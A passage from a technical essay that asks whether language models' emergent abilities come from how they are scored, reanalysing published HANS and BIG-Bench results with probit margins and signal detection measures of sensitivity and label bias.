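Each row removes exactly one wrong digit from the average answer. The all-or-nothing score gains 3 points, then 14, then 42.

The first of their three conditions for apparent emergence is a metric that distorts the error rate in this way. The second is a test set too small to detect weak performance. The model in the first row gets about one answer in 410 right, so it has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems. The third condition is a shortage of large models. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI offered GPT-3 with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, so any rise between them looks like a single jump.

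### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on arithmetic, a standard example of emergence. They asked the four GPT-3 models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy stayed near zero and then rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. Because the outputs were the same, only the metric can account for the difference.

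Next they kept accuracy as the metric and generated more test problems. All four models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as *p*^*K* predicts.

They couldn't query the other model families that showed emergent abilities, so they used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. A truly emergent ability should show a sudden improvement under any reasonable metric, but at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under one of two metrics. Multiple Choice Grade gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise, and Exact String Match gives 1 only for a perfect answer.

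The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics, because it would be unremarkable if nearly all of them did. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on the LaMDA models, whose outputs BIG-Bench makes available. On tasks where LaMDA showed an emergent ability under Multiple Choice Grade, the jumps disappeared when they rescored the outputs with the Brier score. For a two-way question, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave the correct answer.

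They also deliberately produced sudden jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, some cutoffs gave a sharp rise. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on each character separately, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the score required several correct characters in a row.

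Finally, they point out that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some would probably look emergent by chance. They put the number at about a million. Their counts (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000, but the point still holds with that number.

The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, and the GPT-3 and LaMDA results show that it did so in some prominent cases. In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues claim only this and say that large language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer goes further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI): "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

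### An answer with only one label

A model's answer on HANS is a single label, so *K* is 1, *p*^*K* is just *p*, and compounding errors can't explain the flat stretch. The score can still distort progress because researchers take the label with the highest probability. A model that narrowly prefers the wrong label therefore scores the same as one that is almost certain of it, as under Multiple Choice Grade. If researchers instead drew each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, expected accuracy would equal the average probability of the correct label and rise just as smoothly.

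The margin makes this precise. For a non-entailment pair, it is the log-odds of the correct label over entailment, and the model is right when the margin is above zero. (Models trained on MNLI choose among three labels, so the relevant rival to entailment is whichever of neutral and contradiction has the higher probability.) Suppose that the margins of all the non-entailment pairs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of pairs with a margin above zero is then

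accuracy = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The table shows what happens if σ is 1 and each model in a series improves μ by the same amount. The bottom row assumes that all the models get every entailment pair right.

| Mean margin μ | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-entailment accuracy | 0% | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
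| Overall HANS accuracy | 50% | 50% | 51% | 58% | 75% | 92% |

The first two steps add 2 points to non-entailment accuracy and the last three add 82. Overall accuracy stays at 50% and then climbs, much like the published HANS curves, although the margins change gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues' other two conditions also apply here, though test-set size matters less than it does in arithmetic. Of the 15,000 non-entailment pairs, a model with μ at −3 would get about 20 right and one with μ at −2 about 340. An exact count would show this progress, but rounding to whole percentages can hide it. The shortage of strong models is more serious. In Bhargava and colleagues' series of BERTs, most of the rise occurs between two adjacent models, BERT base and BERT large.

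In this formula, accuracy depends only on the ratio of μ to σ, so a change in accuracy doesn't show which of them changed. When μ is negative, accuracy rises if the margins become more spread out, even if their average stays the same. With μ fixed at −2, raising σ from 1 to 2 takes accuracy from 2% to 16%. A small rise from the floor can therefore mean that a model has become less consistent in its mistakes without getting closer to the right answer on a typical pair.

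### Why templates sharpen the step

Accuracy rises more steeply when σ is smaller. Near the threshold, a small improvement δ in the mean margin adds about 0.4 × δ/σ to accuracy. An improvement of 0.1 adds about 4 percentage points if σ is 1 and almost 16 if σ is 0.25.

Margins probably vary little within each HANS subcase, because pairs from one template share a grammatical structure and differ only in their nouns and verbs. If a model wrongly concludes that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced", it will probably make the same mistake with a lawyer and a senator. MNLI pairs have many different structures, so their margins should vary far more. The same steady improvement can therefore produce a gradual rise in accuracy on MNLI and a sudden jump on a HANS subcase.

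The overall HANS score averages 15 non-entailment subcases, and this softens the step if the subcases cross zero at different points. Suppose that the spread is σ_w within a subcase and that the subcase means themselves have a standard deviation of σ_b. If both are normal, average accuracy across many subcases is

Φ(μ / √(σ_w² + σ_b²)).

| Overall mean margin μ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
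| One subcase with σ_w = 0.25 | 0% | 2% | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| Average of many such subcases, with σ_b = 1 | 17% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 83% |

Non-entailment accuracy is an average over only 15 subcases, so it moves in visible steps. Each subcase that flips from 0% to 100% adds about 7 points to that average and 20 points to the score for its heuristic, since each heuristic has five subcases.

McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that the subcases do differ this much, since BERT scored 39% on one lexical overlap subcase and 0% on another. The spread within a subcase isn't always tiny, since in the 39% subcase BERT got some pairs from one template right and others wrong. A smooth curve for HANS as a whole could therefore hide a series of abrupt changes in individual subcases, each of which could come from a smooth change in the margins.

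A small spread also makes scores unstable near the threshold. Two training runs whose mean margins differ by 0.2 could score about 30 points apart on a subcase where σ is 0.25.

### What the published accuracies imply

Under the model of normal margins, converting a non-entailment accuracy to the probit scale gives the value of μ/σ that would produce it. The next table applies this conversion to Bandel and colleagues' results on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

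| Model | Accuracy, 1 epoch | Implied μ/σ | Accuracy, 6 epochs | Implied μ/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tiny | 0.2% | −2.9 | 2.7% | −1.9 |
| BERT mini | 3.8% | −1.8 | 35.3% | −0.4 |
| BERT medium | 13.4% | −1.1 | 33.7% | −0.4 |
| BERT base | 3.6% | −1.8 | 43.5% | −0.2 |
| BERT large | 27.6% | −0.6 | 68.0% | 0.5 |
| RoBERTa base | 9.7% | −1.3 | 76.8% | 0.7 |
| RoBERTa large | 81.4% | 0.9 | 92.4% | 1.4 |

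After one epoch, RoBERTa large is 72 points more accurate than RoBERTa base, while BERT medium is only 13 points more accurate than BERT tiny. The corresponding gains in μ/σ are almost the same, at 2.2 and 1.8. So the right-or-wrong score accounts for much of the contrast between flat and steep stretches.

The right-or-wrong score doesn't account for all of the late rise. The gain between the two small BERTs comes with a rise of 0.45 in MNLI accuracy on the probit scale, and the gain between the two RoBERTas with a rise of only 0.09. Per unit of progress on MNLI, implied margins still improve about six times as fast between the RoBERTas as between the BERTs. Longer training raises the implied margin even more relative to MNLI accuracy. Between the first and sixth epochs, RoBERTa base's implied μ/σ rises by 2.0 and its MNLI accuracy by less than 0.06 on the probit scale.

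The implied margins also don't rise steadily from model to model. After one epoch, BERT base's margin is back at BERT mini's level. Some of the small BERTs' early progress came only from answering "entailment" less often.

These values are also rough because each accuracy pools five subcases, and the pooled margins may not be normally distributed. If accuracy were 100% on one subcase and 0% on the other four, the pooled accuracy would be 20% and the implied μ/σ would be −0.8, which does not describe any of the five. Measuring the margins directly would avoid this problem.

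### Tipping points under continuous measures

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, jumps should disappear under a continuous metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models.

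They plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size, which most earlier work had used. Models of different sizes with equal loss performed about equally well. On eight of the 12 datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K (math word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

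Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the average probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement is misleading. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors over all the options, and lower is better. When each of four options is equally likely to be correct, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, even though neither uses the question. They therefore count only a score below 0.75 as evidence of ability, and the models got there only after the loss fell past the threshold.

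They apply the same standard to Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA results. The four tasks have two, two, four and five options, so the guessing baselines are 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, assuming Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options. Only the largest LaMDA model beats these baselines. The two groups read the same curves in opposite ways, but both can be partly right, since the smaller models may have become less confident in wrong answers long before they could pick out the right one.

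The same objection applies to HANS. A model that is certain of entailment on every pair has a Brier score of 0 on the entailment half and 2 on the non-entailment half, or 1 on average. A model that gives both labels 50% on every pair scores 0.5, half as much, though neither model can tell the two kinds of pair apart. The margins on the non-entailment half would also rise from far below zero to zero. A smooth rise in these margins is therefore evidence of progress only if the margins on the entailment half don't fall by as much. Otherwise, the rise may reflect only a weaker bias toward the entailment label.

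The margin compares the correct and incorrect options by definition, and another of Du and colleagues' objections supports using such a measure. An earlier study of BIG-Bench had found that the perplexity of correct options improves smoothly on almost all tasks. Du and colleagues reply that perplexity can fall for the correct and incorrect options at the same time, so a proper metric has to compare the two.

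Their flat stretch also starts from a different point than the one on HANS. A model that guesses on MMLU gives the correct option a probability of about 25%. If its log-odds for that option rise by 0.1, the probability rises by nearly 2 percentage points, so progress should show up early. On a HANS pair with a margin of −4, the correct label has a probability of 1.8%, and the same rise in log-odds adds less than 0.2 points, so even a continuous score can look flat. The scoring explanation is therefore more plausible for HANS, where models start out confidently wrong, than for MMLU.

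Du and colleagues propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If η is the loss at the threshold, performance above chance is zero when the loss is above η and a smoothly rising function of falling loss below it. For a fixed amount of training data, they use the scaling law

loss(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α,

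where *L*∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove and α is now positive. The ability then appears at a size of *N*₀ × (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α). Below this size, models guess.

This describes a late start followed by a gradual climb. It contradicts the idea that the models were improving at these tasks all along, but it doesn't support the claim that performance shoots up at the threshold. The 2.2 loss threshold doesn't apply directly to the models tested on HANS, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues also tested their models by prompting, whereas the HANS studies fine-tuned theirs.

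### Jumps within a single training run

More recently, some researchers have looked for jumps during training, where they can follow one model closely. The clearest case involves induction heads, components that let a model continue a repeated sequence. If the text contains A B C and later A B, they help the model predict C. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds strong evidence for a real transition in experiments by Olsson and colleagues. The heads formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models got sharply better at using earlier parts of the text in the same window, and the training loss, a continuous measure, showed a small bump.

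Olsson and colleagues also changed the models so that the induction mechanism could form within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The choice of metric can't explain why changing a model's design moves the jump. But even here, researchers found the internal signs after the fact, and the survey notes that nearly all the evidence for such early-warning signals comes from finished training runs.

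Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a transition in a far smaller model, which had 3.6 million parameters and was trained to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They tracked average word length, the numbers of correct and incorrect words, and vocabulary diversity. Several of these measures changed abruptly at the same point in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

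Hong and Hong present their measures as avoiding Schaeffer and colleagues' objection because none of the measures depends on a cutoff. But a word counts as correct only if every character in it is right, so word accuracy follows the same *p*^*K* pattern. A model that gets each character right 70% of the time will spell about 17% of five-letter words correctly, and at 90% it will spell about 59% correctly. At least one of the abrupt changes could therefore come from gradual improvement in predicting characters, which would also explain why the loss curve looks smooth.

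Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, take the two accounts to be compatible. They prove that a jump in a thresholded score doesn't imply a jump in the model's underlying confidence. If the gap between that confidence and certainty shrinks as *a*/λ^α, where λ is scale and *a* and α are positive constants, the confidence passes a threshold τ by the scale

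λ_τ = (*a*/(1 − τ))^(1/α).

If all *k* parts of an answer must be right, this scale grows by a factor of *k*^(1/α). With α at 0.5, a four-part answer needs a scale 16 times as large.

Alpay and Alakkad also tested a panel of current language models on structured answers of this kind. The exact-match score stayed near zero until one system passed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly. A single system above the threshold is weak evidence for the shape of a curve, but the result matches what Schaeffer and colleagues found with GPT-3. Alpay and Alakkad then gave the models feedback from an automatic checker. They report that this removed a threshold that came from the metric but left a real gap in arithmetic ability. If the method holds up, researchers could distinguish a metric artifact from a real gap in ability by helping the model correct its near misses and checking whether the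 jump remains.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) review the debate in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and conclude that an abrupt benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They report that continuous metrics smooth out some of the jumps, but that others persist, for example as clusters of good and bad training runs. To identify emergence, they would ask whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing that mechanism changes the behavior, and whether a description of the mechanism predicts the behavior without the details of the model's weights. Researchers have asked these questions about only a handful of the 137 abilities that Wei listed.

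Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, goes further and argues that the dispute over metrics misses what emergence is. In this view, neural networks are complex nonlinear systems whose abilities belong to the whole network rather than to any single part, even if those abilities develop smoothly. Even if this is correct, it does not show whether HANS accuracy rises late because of the scoring. Berti and colleagues' test is more useful here because it would look for a mechanism that handles syntax and check whether it appears before, during or after the rise.

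### What a smooth margin would settle

If the margins on HANS turned out to rise smoothly, the scoring would explain why accuracy seems to jump, but the models could still have changed. Suppose a model's margin on a non-entailment pair is the sum of two influences. Word overlap pushes toward entailment with a strength of 4, and sentence structure pushes toward the correct label with a strength of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in six successive models. The margins are then −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1, as in the earlier table. The last model gets most pairs right although it relies on word overlap as much as the first did.

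Another series could produce exactly the same margins if the overlap influence fell from 4 to 0 while the structural influence rose only from 0 to 1. Those models would have abandoned the shortcut, but margins on the non-entailment half alone can't distinguish them from the first series. The difference matters outside HANS. On pairs with unfamiliar sentence structures, for instance, the first series would fall back on word overlap and the second would not.

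The margin can also change without affecting the answers. If a model becomes more confident in everything and all its log-odds double, a mean margin of −2 becomes −4, so a plot of raw margins would show a decline even though accuracy stays the same. Dividing the mean by the spread removes this effect, but researchers would have to do it for each subcase because the subcases behave so differently. Even with a continuous measure, researchers' choices can therefore change the curve's shape.

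People who use the model often need only the label. A program that filters documents by whether they support a claim, for example, uses the label and ignores the margin. Its users gain almost nothing when the margin improves from −4 to −2 but a great deal when it improves from −1 to 1, so the jump in usefulness is real even if it comes from a gradual change. Schaeffer and colleagues concede something close to this when they write that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no studies on whether people's judgments also have thresholds. For a user who sees the probabilities, however, a model that gives the correct label a 40% probability is already more useful than one that gives it 2%.

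The margin is most useful for prediction. If two successive models had exact accuracies of 0.1% and 2.3%, a researcher who trusted the normal model could infer values of μ/σ of about −3 and −2, and predict that two more steps of the same size would bring accuracy to 50%. Accuracy does not allow this kind of prediction on a subcase with little spread. BERT's 0% on sentences that swap subject and object is consistent with a mean margin either just below zero or far below it. In the first case, a slightly stronger model might solve the subcase, and in the second, several generations might still fail. Anyone who has the trained model can tell the two cases apart by recording the log-odds of the labels before choosing the highest.

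## How label bias can imitate or hide a rise

Accuracy on the non-entailment pairs can rise just because a model answers "entailment" less often. It can also stay near zero while the model gets better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, if the model's bias toward "entailment" is so strong that the improvement rarely changes its answer. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates this bias from the ability to tell the pairs apart.

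### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

On HANS, a hit is an "entailment" answer to an entailment pair, and a false alarm is an "entailment" answer to a non-entailment pair. The hit rate equals entailment accuracy, and the false-alarm rate equals 100% minus non-entailment accuracy.

The theory assumes that each pair gives the model some amount of evidence for entailment, and that the model answers "entailment" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence forms two bell curves, one for each kind of pair. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between their centers, measured in units of their shared spread. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centers. If z is the probit conversion from the earlier sections,

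d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell the two kinds of pair apart. A negative *c* means it leans toward "entailment". The table shows how accuracy changes when only the threshold moves.

| Criterion *c* | d′ = 0: entailment / non-entailment accuracy | d′ = 1: entailment / non-entailment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
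| −2 | 98% / 2% | 99% / 7% |
| −1 | 84% / 16% | 93% / 31% |
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 69% / 69% |

A model with no ability (d′ = 0) can go from 2% to 50% on the non-entailment pairs by becoming less biased. A model with a d′ of 1 and a strong bias gets 7% of these pairs right, while a model with no ability and a weaker bias gets 16%. The implied μ/σ of the previous section combines ability and bias, since it equals d′/2 + *c*.

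Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give an example from a test in which models must decide whether to call a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

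Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what words like "probably" and "might" imply, and most models had a fixed preference for one answer. They measured accuracy separately on questions where the answer is yes and questions where it is no, and scored each model by the lower of the two. Only nine models scored above chance. A low score means that a model's answers aren't usable as they stand, but the model may still distinguish the two kinds of question, which d′ measures.

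### The fine-tuned models again

Bandel and colleagues published both accuracies for the lexical overlap part of HANS, so we can calculate d′ for their seven fine-tuned models.

| Model | Non-entailment accuracy, 1 / 6 epochs | d′, 1 / 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT tiny | 0.2 / 2.7 | 0.21 / 0.05 |
| BERT mini | 3.8 / 35.3 | −0.12 / −0.03 |
| BERT medium | 13.4 / 33.7 | −0.09 / 0.13 |
| BERT base | 3.6 / 43.5 | 0.13 / 0.14 |
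| BERT large | 27.6 / 68.0 | 0.75 / 1.41 |
| RoBERTa base | 9.7 / 76.8 | 1.21 / 2.79 |
| RoBERTa large | 81.4 / 92.4 | 3.77 / 4.08 |

The d′ values confirm that the smaller BERTs gained mostly by answering "entailment" less often. BERT base's d′ did not change while its non-entailment accuracy rose by 40 points.

For the three strongest models, d′ climbs steeply, so the late rise remains after correcting for bias. The correction also makes the flat stretch flatter. After one epoch, the implied margin was 1.8 higher for BERT medium than for BERT tiny, but d′ did not increase, so the gain was only a change in bias.

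A debiasing method can create the same false impression. *UNMASK* reports results for LEACE, which removes a chosen feature from a model's internal representations. LEACE gives strong scores on the non-entailment pairs, but entailment accuracy drops to 72% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, compared with above 97% for every other method. Looking only at the non-entailment pairs would make LEACE seem better than it is.

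### Megatron-Turing NLG on HANS

Researchers can also test a model on HANS by prompting it, without fine-tuning. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) did this in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, with a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. They turned each pair into a question with the possible answers "True" and "False" and took the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability. Some prompts also contained solved examples, known as shots, from HANS subcases other than the one being tested, so the model could not succeed by imitating a pair with the same structure.

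| Model | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 54.8 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) | 51.6 | 60.0 | 73.2 |

Without examples, the larger model scored lower than GPT-2. Smith and colleagues attribute the larger model's score to a strong built-in bias toward one of the two answers. The model also assigned an average of only 70% of its probability to "True" and "False" combined, which rose to 100% with two examples.

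A model with a d′ of 1.6 and a criterion of −2 would score only about 56% on a balanced test, so a score near 50% is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

With two examples, the model reached 70.2%. Smith and colleagues found that the labels of the examples strongly affected its answers, with the model answering "non-entailment" more often when the prompt contained more non-entailment examples. When they used only entailment examples, accuracy rose to 73%. This suggests that the model had been answering "non-entailment" too often, which is the opposite of what the overlap shortcut predicts.

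The best result, 78.6%, came from combining more examples with a shifted decision threshold. Shifting the threshold changes how much evidence is needed to accept one of the answers. It can't change d′, because the model's evidence stays the same. On a balanced test, the highest accuracy that a given d′ allows is Φ(d′/2), so the three scores imply a d′ of at least 1.06, 1.23 and 1.59. Some of the last gain may come from the added examples, so the 8.4-point difference between the first and last scores is not a clean measure of how much bias had lowered accuracy.

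Shifting the threshold is an older idea. Hasan and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers estimated a model's bias toward each label by giving it an input with no content, then divided this bias out of its answers, which greatly improved accuracy.

But one shift cannot correct every kind of pair. Smith and colleagues list the model's accuracy on all 30 HANS subcases with 32 examples in the prompt and the bias adjusted. Averaging the subcases gives the following results.

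| Part of HANS | Entailment accuracy | Non-entailment accuracy | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 63.8 | 97.5 | 2.32 | +0.81 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 60.9 | 1.27 | −0.36 |
| Constituent | 76.1 | 70.3 | 1.24 | −0.09 |
| All | 74.6 | 76.2 | 1.38 | +0.03 |

Overall, the model has almost no bias left. It still leans toward non-entailment when the hypothesis only rearranges the premise's words, and toward entailment when the hypothesis appears word for word in the premise. Smith and colleagues conclude that it relies at least partly on the heuristics. (The average accuracy here is 75.4%, so the 78.6% presumably comes from a different number of examples.)

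GPT-2 never did much better than chance with any number of examples. Bias could also be hiding some ability in GPT-2, but a lack of ability is more likely, because examples helped the larger model overcome its bias and didn't help GPT-2. We can't tell from two models of such different sizes where between them the rise begins, or how steep it is.

### A U-shaped curve with two different causes

Comparing three sizes of one model family is a better test. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built Shortcut Suite, a set of tests that includes 3,000 pairs for each of the three HANS heuristics, half of them entailment. They prompted eight chat models, including Meta's Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains no examples. The d′ and *c* columns below are calculated from the two accuracies they report for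 each model.

| Part of HANS | Model | Entailment accuracy | Non-entailment accuracy | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 7B | 76.9 | 40.0 | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| | 13B | 99.0 | 42.2 | 2.13 | −1.26 |
| | 70B | 66.9 | 40.7 | 0.20 | −0.34 |
| Subsequence | 7B | 72.8 | 46.4 | 0.52 | −0.35 |
| | 13B | 99.7 | 6.0 | 1.19 | −2.15 |
| | 70B | 61.6 | 53.8 | 0.39 | −0.10 |
| Constituent | 7B | 60.6 | 25.4 | −0.39 | −0.47 |
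| | 13B | 95.9 | 0.8 | −0.67 | −2.07 |
| | 70B | 77.8 | 34.9 | 0.38 | −0.58 |

Non-entailment accuracy is U-shaped on both the subsequence and the constituent pairs. It looks as if the 13B model relied on the shortcut and the 70B model did not.

The d′ values on the subsequence pairs contradict this, because the 13B model has the highest of the three and the 70B model has the lowest. The 13B model rarely answered "non-entailment" but was usually right when it did, giving that answer on about 90 of the 1,500 non-entailment pairs and only about 5 of the 1,500 entailment pairs. With a neutral threshold, the three models' non-entailment accuracies would be 60%, 72% and 58%, so accuracy would rise and then fall with model size instead of following a U.

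The 13B model's bias doesn't appear to be specific to HANS. In the same study, it still favored "entailment" on ordinary MNLI pairs, where the three labels were equally common, while the 7B model favored "neutral".

On the constituent pairs, the 7B and 13B models have a negative d′. The 7B model answered "entailment" on 75% of the non-entailment pairs and only 61% of the entailment pairs. A general preference for "entailment" can't explain this, because it would shift the threshold for all pairs alike. A negative d′ means that the evidence itself favors the wrong answer. Laubrock (2026) makes this argument in *Represented but misread* about models that judged whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

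At 70 billion parameters, d′ is positive. Non-entailment accuracy rises by 9.5 points from the smallest model to the largest even though the bias toward "entailment" grows slightly, so this part of the rise reflects a change in how the models tell the pairs apart. Bias still accounts for most of the depth of the U. With the 7B model's criterion, the 13B model's non-entailment accuracy would have been about 21% rather than 0.8%.

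The lexical overlap pairs show that bias can also flatten a curve. Non-entailment accuracy is 40%, 42% and 41%, so size appears to make no difference, but d′ rises from 0.48 to 2.13 and then falls to 0.20.

Dong and colleagues estimated sensitivity and a criterion for 44 open models on questions about whether using a tool would be wise in a given situation. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. The criterion was stable for each model, but size didn't determine it. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria on opposite sides of neutral. One release with an unusual criterion can therefore bend a curve through three models, which may explain the jump in bias at 13 billion parameters.

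Yuan and colleagues also tested the next generation, Llama 3, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They concluded that the larger model still did worse on the subsequence and constituent pairs that contradict the shortcut.

| Part of HANS | Model | Entailment accuracy | Non-entailment accuracy | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 8B | 84.3 | 89.2 | 2.24 | +0.12 |
| | 70B | 94.3 | 96.8 | 3.43 | +0.14 |
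| Subsequence | 8B | 88.3 | 48.3 | 1.15 | −0.62 |
| | 70B | 99.7 | 39.9 | 2.49 | −1.50 |
| Constituent | 8B | 79.0 | 40.1 | 0.56 | −0.53 |
| | 70B | 83.9 | 11.1 | −0.23 | −1.11 |

On the subsequence pairs, non-entailment accuracy falls by 8 points while d′ more than doubles. The larger model is better at telling entailment from non-entailment, but its stronger bias toward answering "entailment" lowers its non-entailment accuracy. On the constituent pairs, d′ falls too, so the larger model is worse at telling the two labels apart.

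### The same models with different prompts

The shape of the curve also depends on the prompt. Yuan and colleagues used three prompts besides the zero-shot one. The few-shot prompt adds three random MNLI examples. The chain-of-thought prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step before answering. The third combines the two, with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for the examples. Each cell below gives the results for the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat, in that order.

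| Part of HANS | Prompt | Non-entailment accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsequence | Zero-shot | 46.4, 6.0, 53.8 | 0.52, 1.19, 0.39 |
| | Few-shot | 59.5, 12.4, 3.1 | 0.32, −0.01, 1.01 |
| | Chain of thought | 42.1, 56.8, 44.7 | 0.12, 0.23, 0.38 |
| | Few-shot with chain of thought | 37.7, 37.2, 54.0 | 0.22, −0.21, 0.57 |
| Constituent | Zero-shot | 25.4, 0.8, 34.9 | −0.39, −0.67, 0.38 |
| | Few-shot | 33.1, 12.1, 1.6 | −0.29, 0.26, 0.51 |
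| | Chain of thought | 34.1, 41.7, 25.3 | −0.07, −0.11, −0.08 |
| | Few-shot with chain of thought | 42.1, 32.6, 38.4 | 0.17, 0.09, 0.51 |

On the subsequence pairs, the accuracy of the same three models falls and then rises, declines steadily, rises and then falls, or stays flat and then rises, depending on the prompt. A researcher who had tried only one of these prompts could have reported inverse scaling, U-shaped scaling or an emergent ability.

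With the few-shot prompt, non-entailment accuracy on the constituent pairs falls from 33.1% to 1.6% as the models grow, while d′ rises from −0.29 to 0.51. Accuracy is misleading here because the examples made the 70B model answer "entailment" almost every time. Its d′ of 0.51 is based on about 24 correct "non-entailment" answers and about 6 wrong ones, which are too few to establish an improvement, but it shows no sign of a decline.

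Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts with zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Their Llama 2 results are at least as consistent with larger models often being more biased toward "entailment" and sometimes being slightly better at telling the pairs apart.

Chain-of-thought prompts mostly weaken the bias. For Llama 3 70B, reasoning step by step raised non-entailment accuracy on the constituent pairs from 11.1% to 71.6% but lowered entailment accuracy from 83.9% to 48.5%. d′ also rose, from −0.23 to 0.53, but if the threshold had stayed in place, that gain would have raised non-entailment accuracy only to about 20%. On the subsequence pairs, the prompt raised non-entailment accuracy from 39.9% to 58.2%, while d′ fell from 2.49 to 1.75.

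The choice of examples matters as well. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 either three MNLI examples or examples from the HANS sets themselves.

| Part of HANS | Measure | No examples | MNLI examples | HANS examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Non-entailment accuracy | 83.8 | 38.7 | 90.3 |
| | d′ | 1.50 | 1.21 | 2.39 |
| Subsequence | Non-entailment accuracy | 58.3 | 23.3 | 56.3 |
| | d′ | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.06 |
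| Constituent | Non-entailment accuracy | 40.2 | 9.3 | 35.0 |
| | d′ | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

They conclude that the HANS examples work better than the MNLI examples but worse than no examples. That is true of non-entailment accuracy on two of the three parts, but by d′ the HANS examples beat the prompt without examples on all three. The MNLI examples lowered GPT-3.5's non-entailment accuracy by 31 to 45 points, but its d′ rose on two parts.

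The differences between prompts are small compared with the difference between weak and strong models. On the subsequence and constituent pairs, GPT-4's d′ is between 1.9 and 3.3 with all four prompts, and no Llama 2 model gets above 1.2 with any prompt. So these models differ greatly in discrimination as well, though the smaller ups and downs within a family may not mean much. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so GPT-4 can't be placed on the size axis.

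### Where the calculation can go wrong

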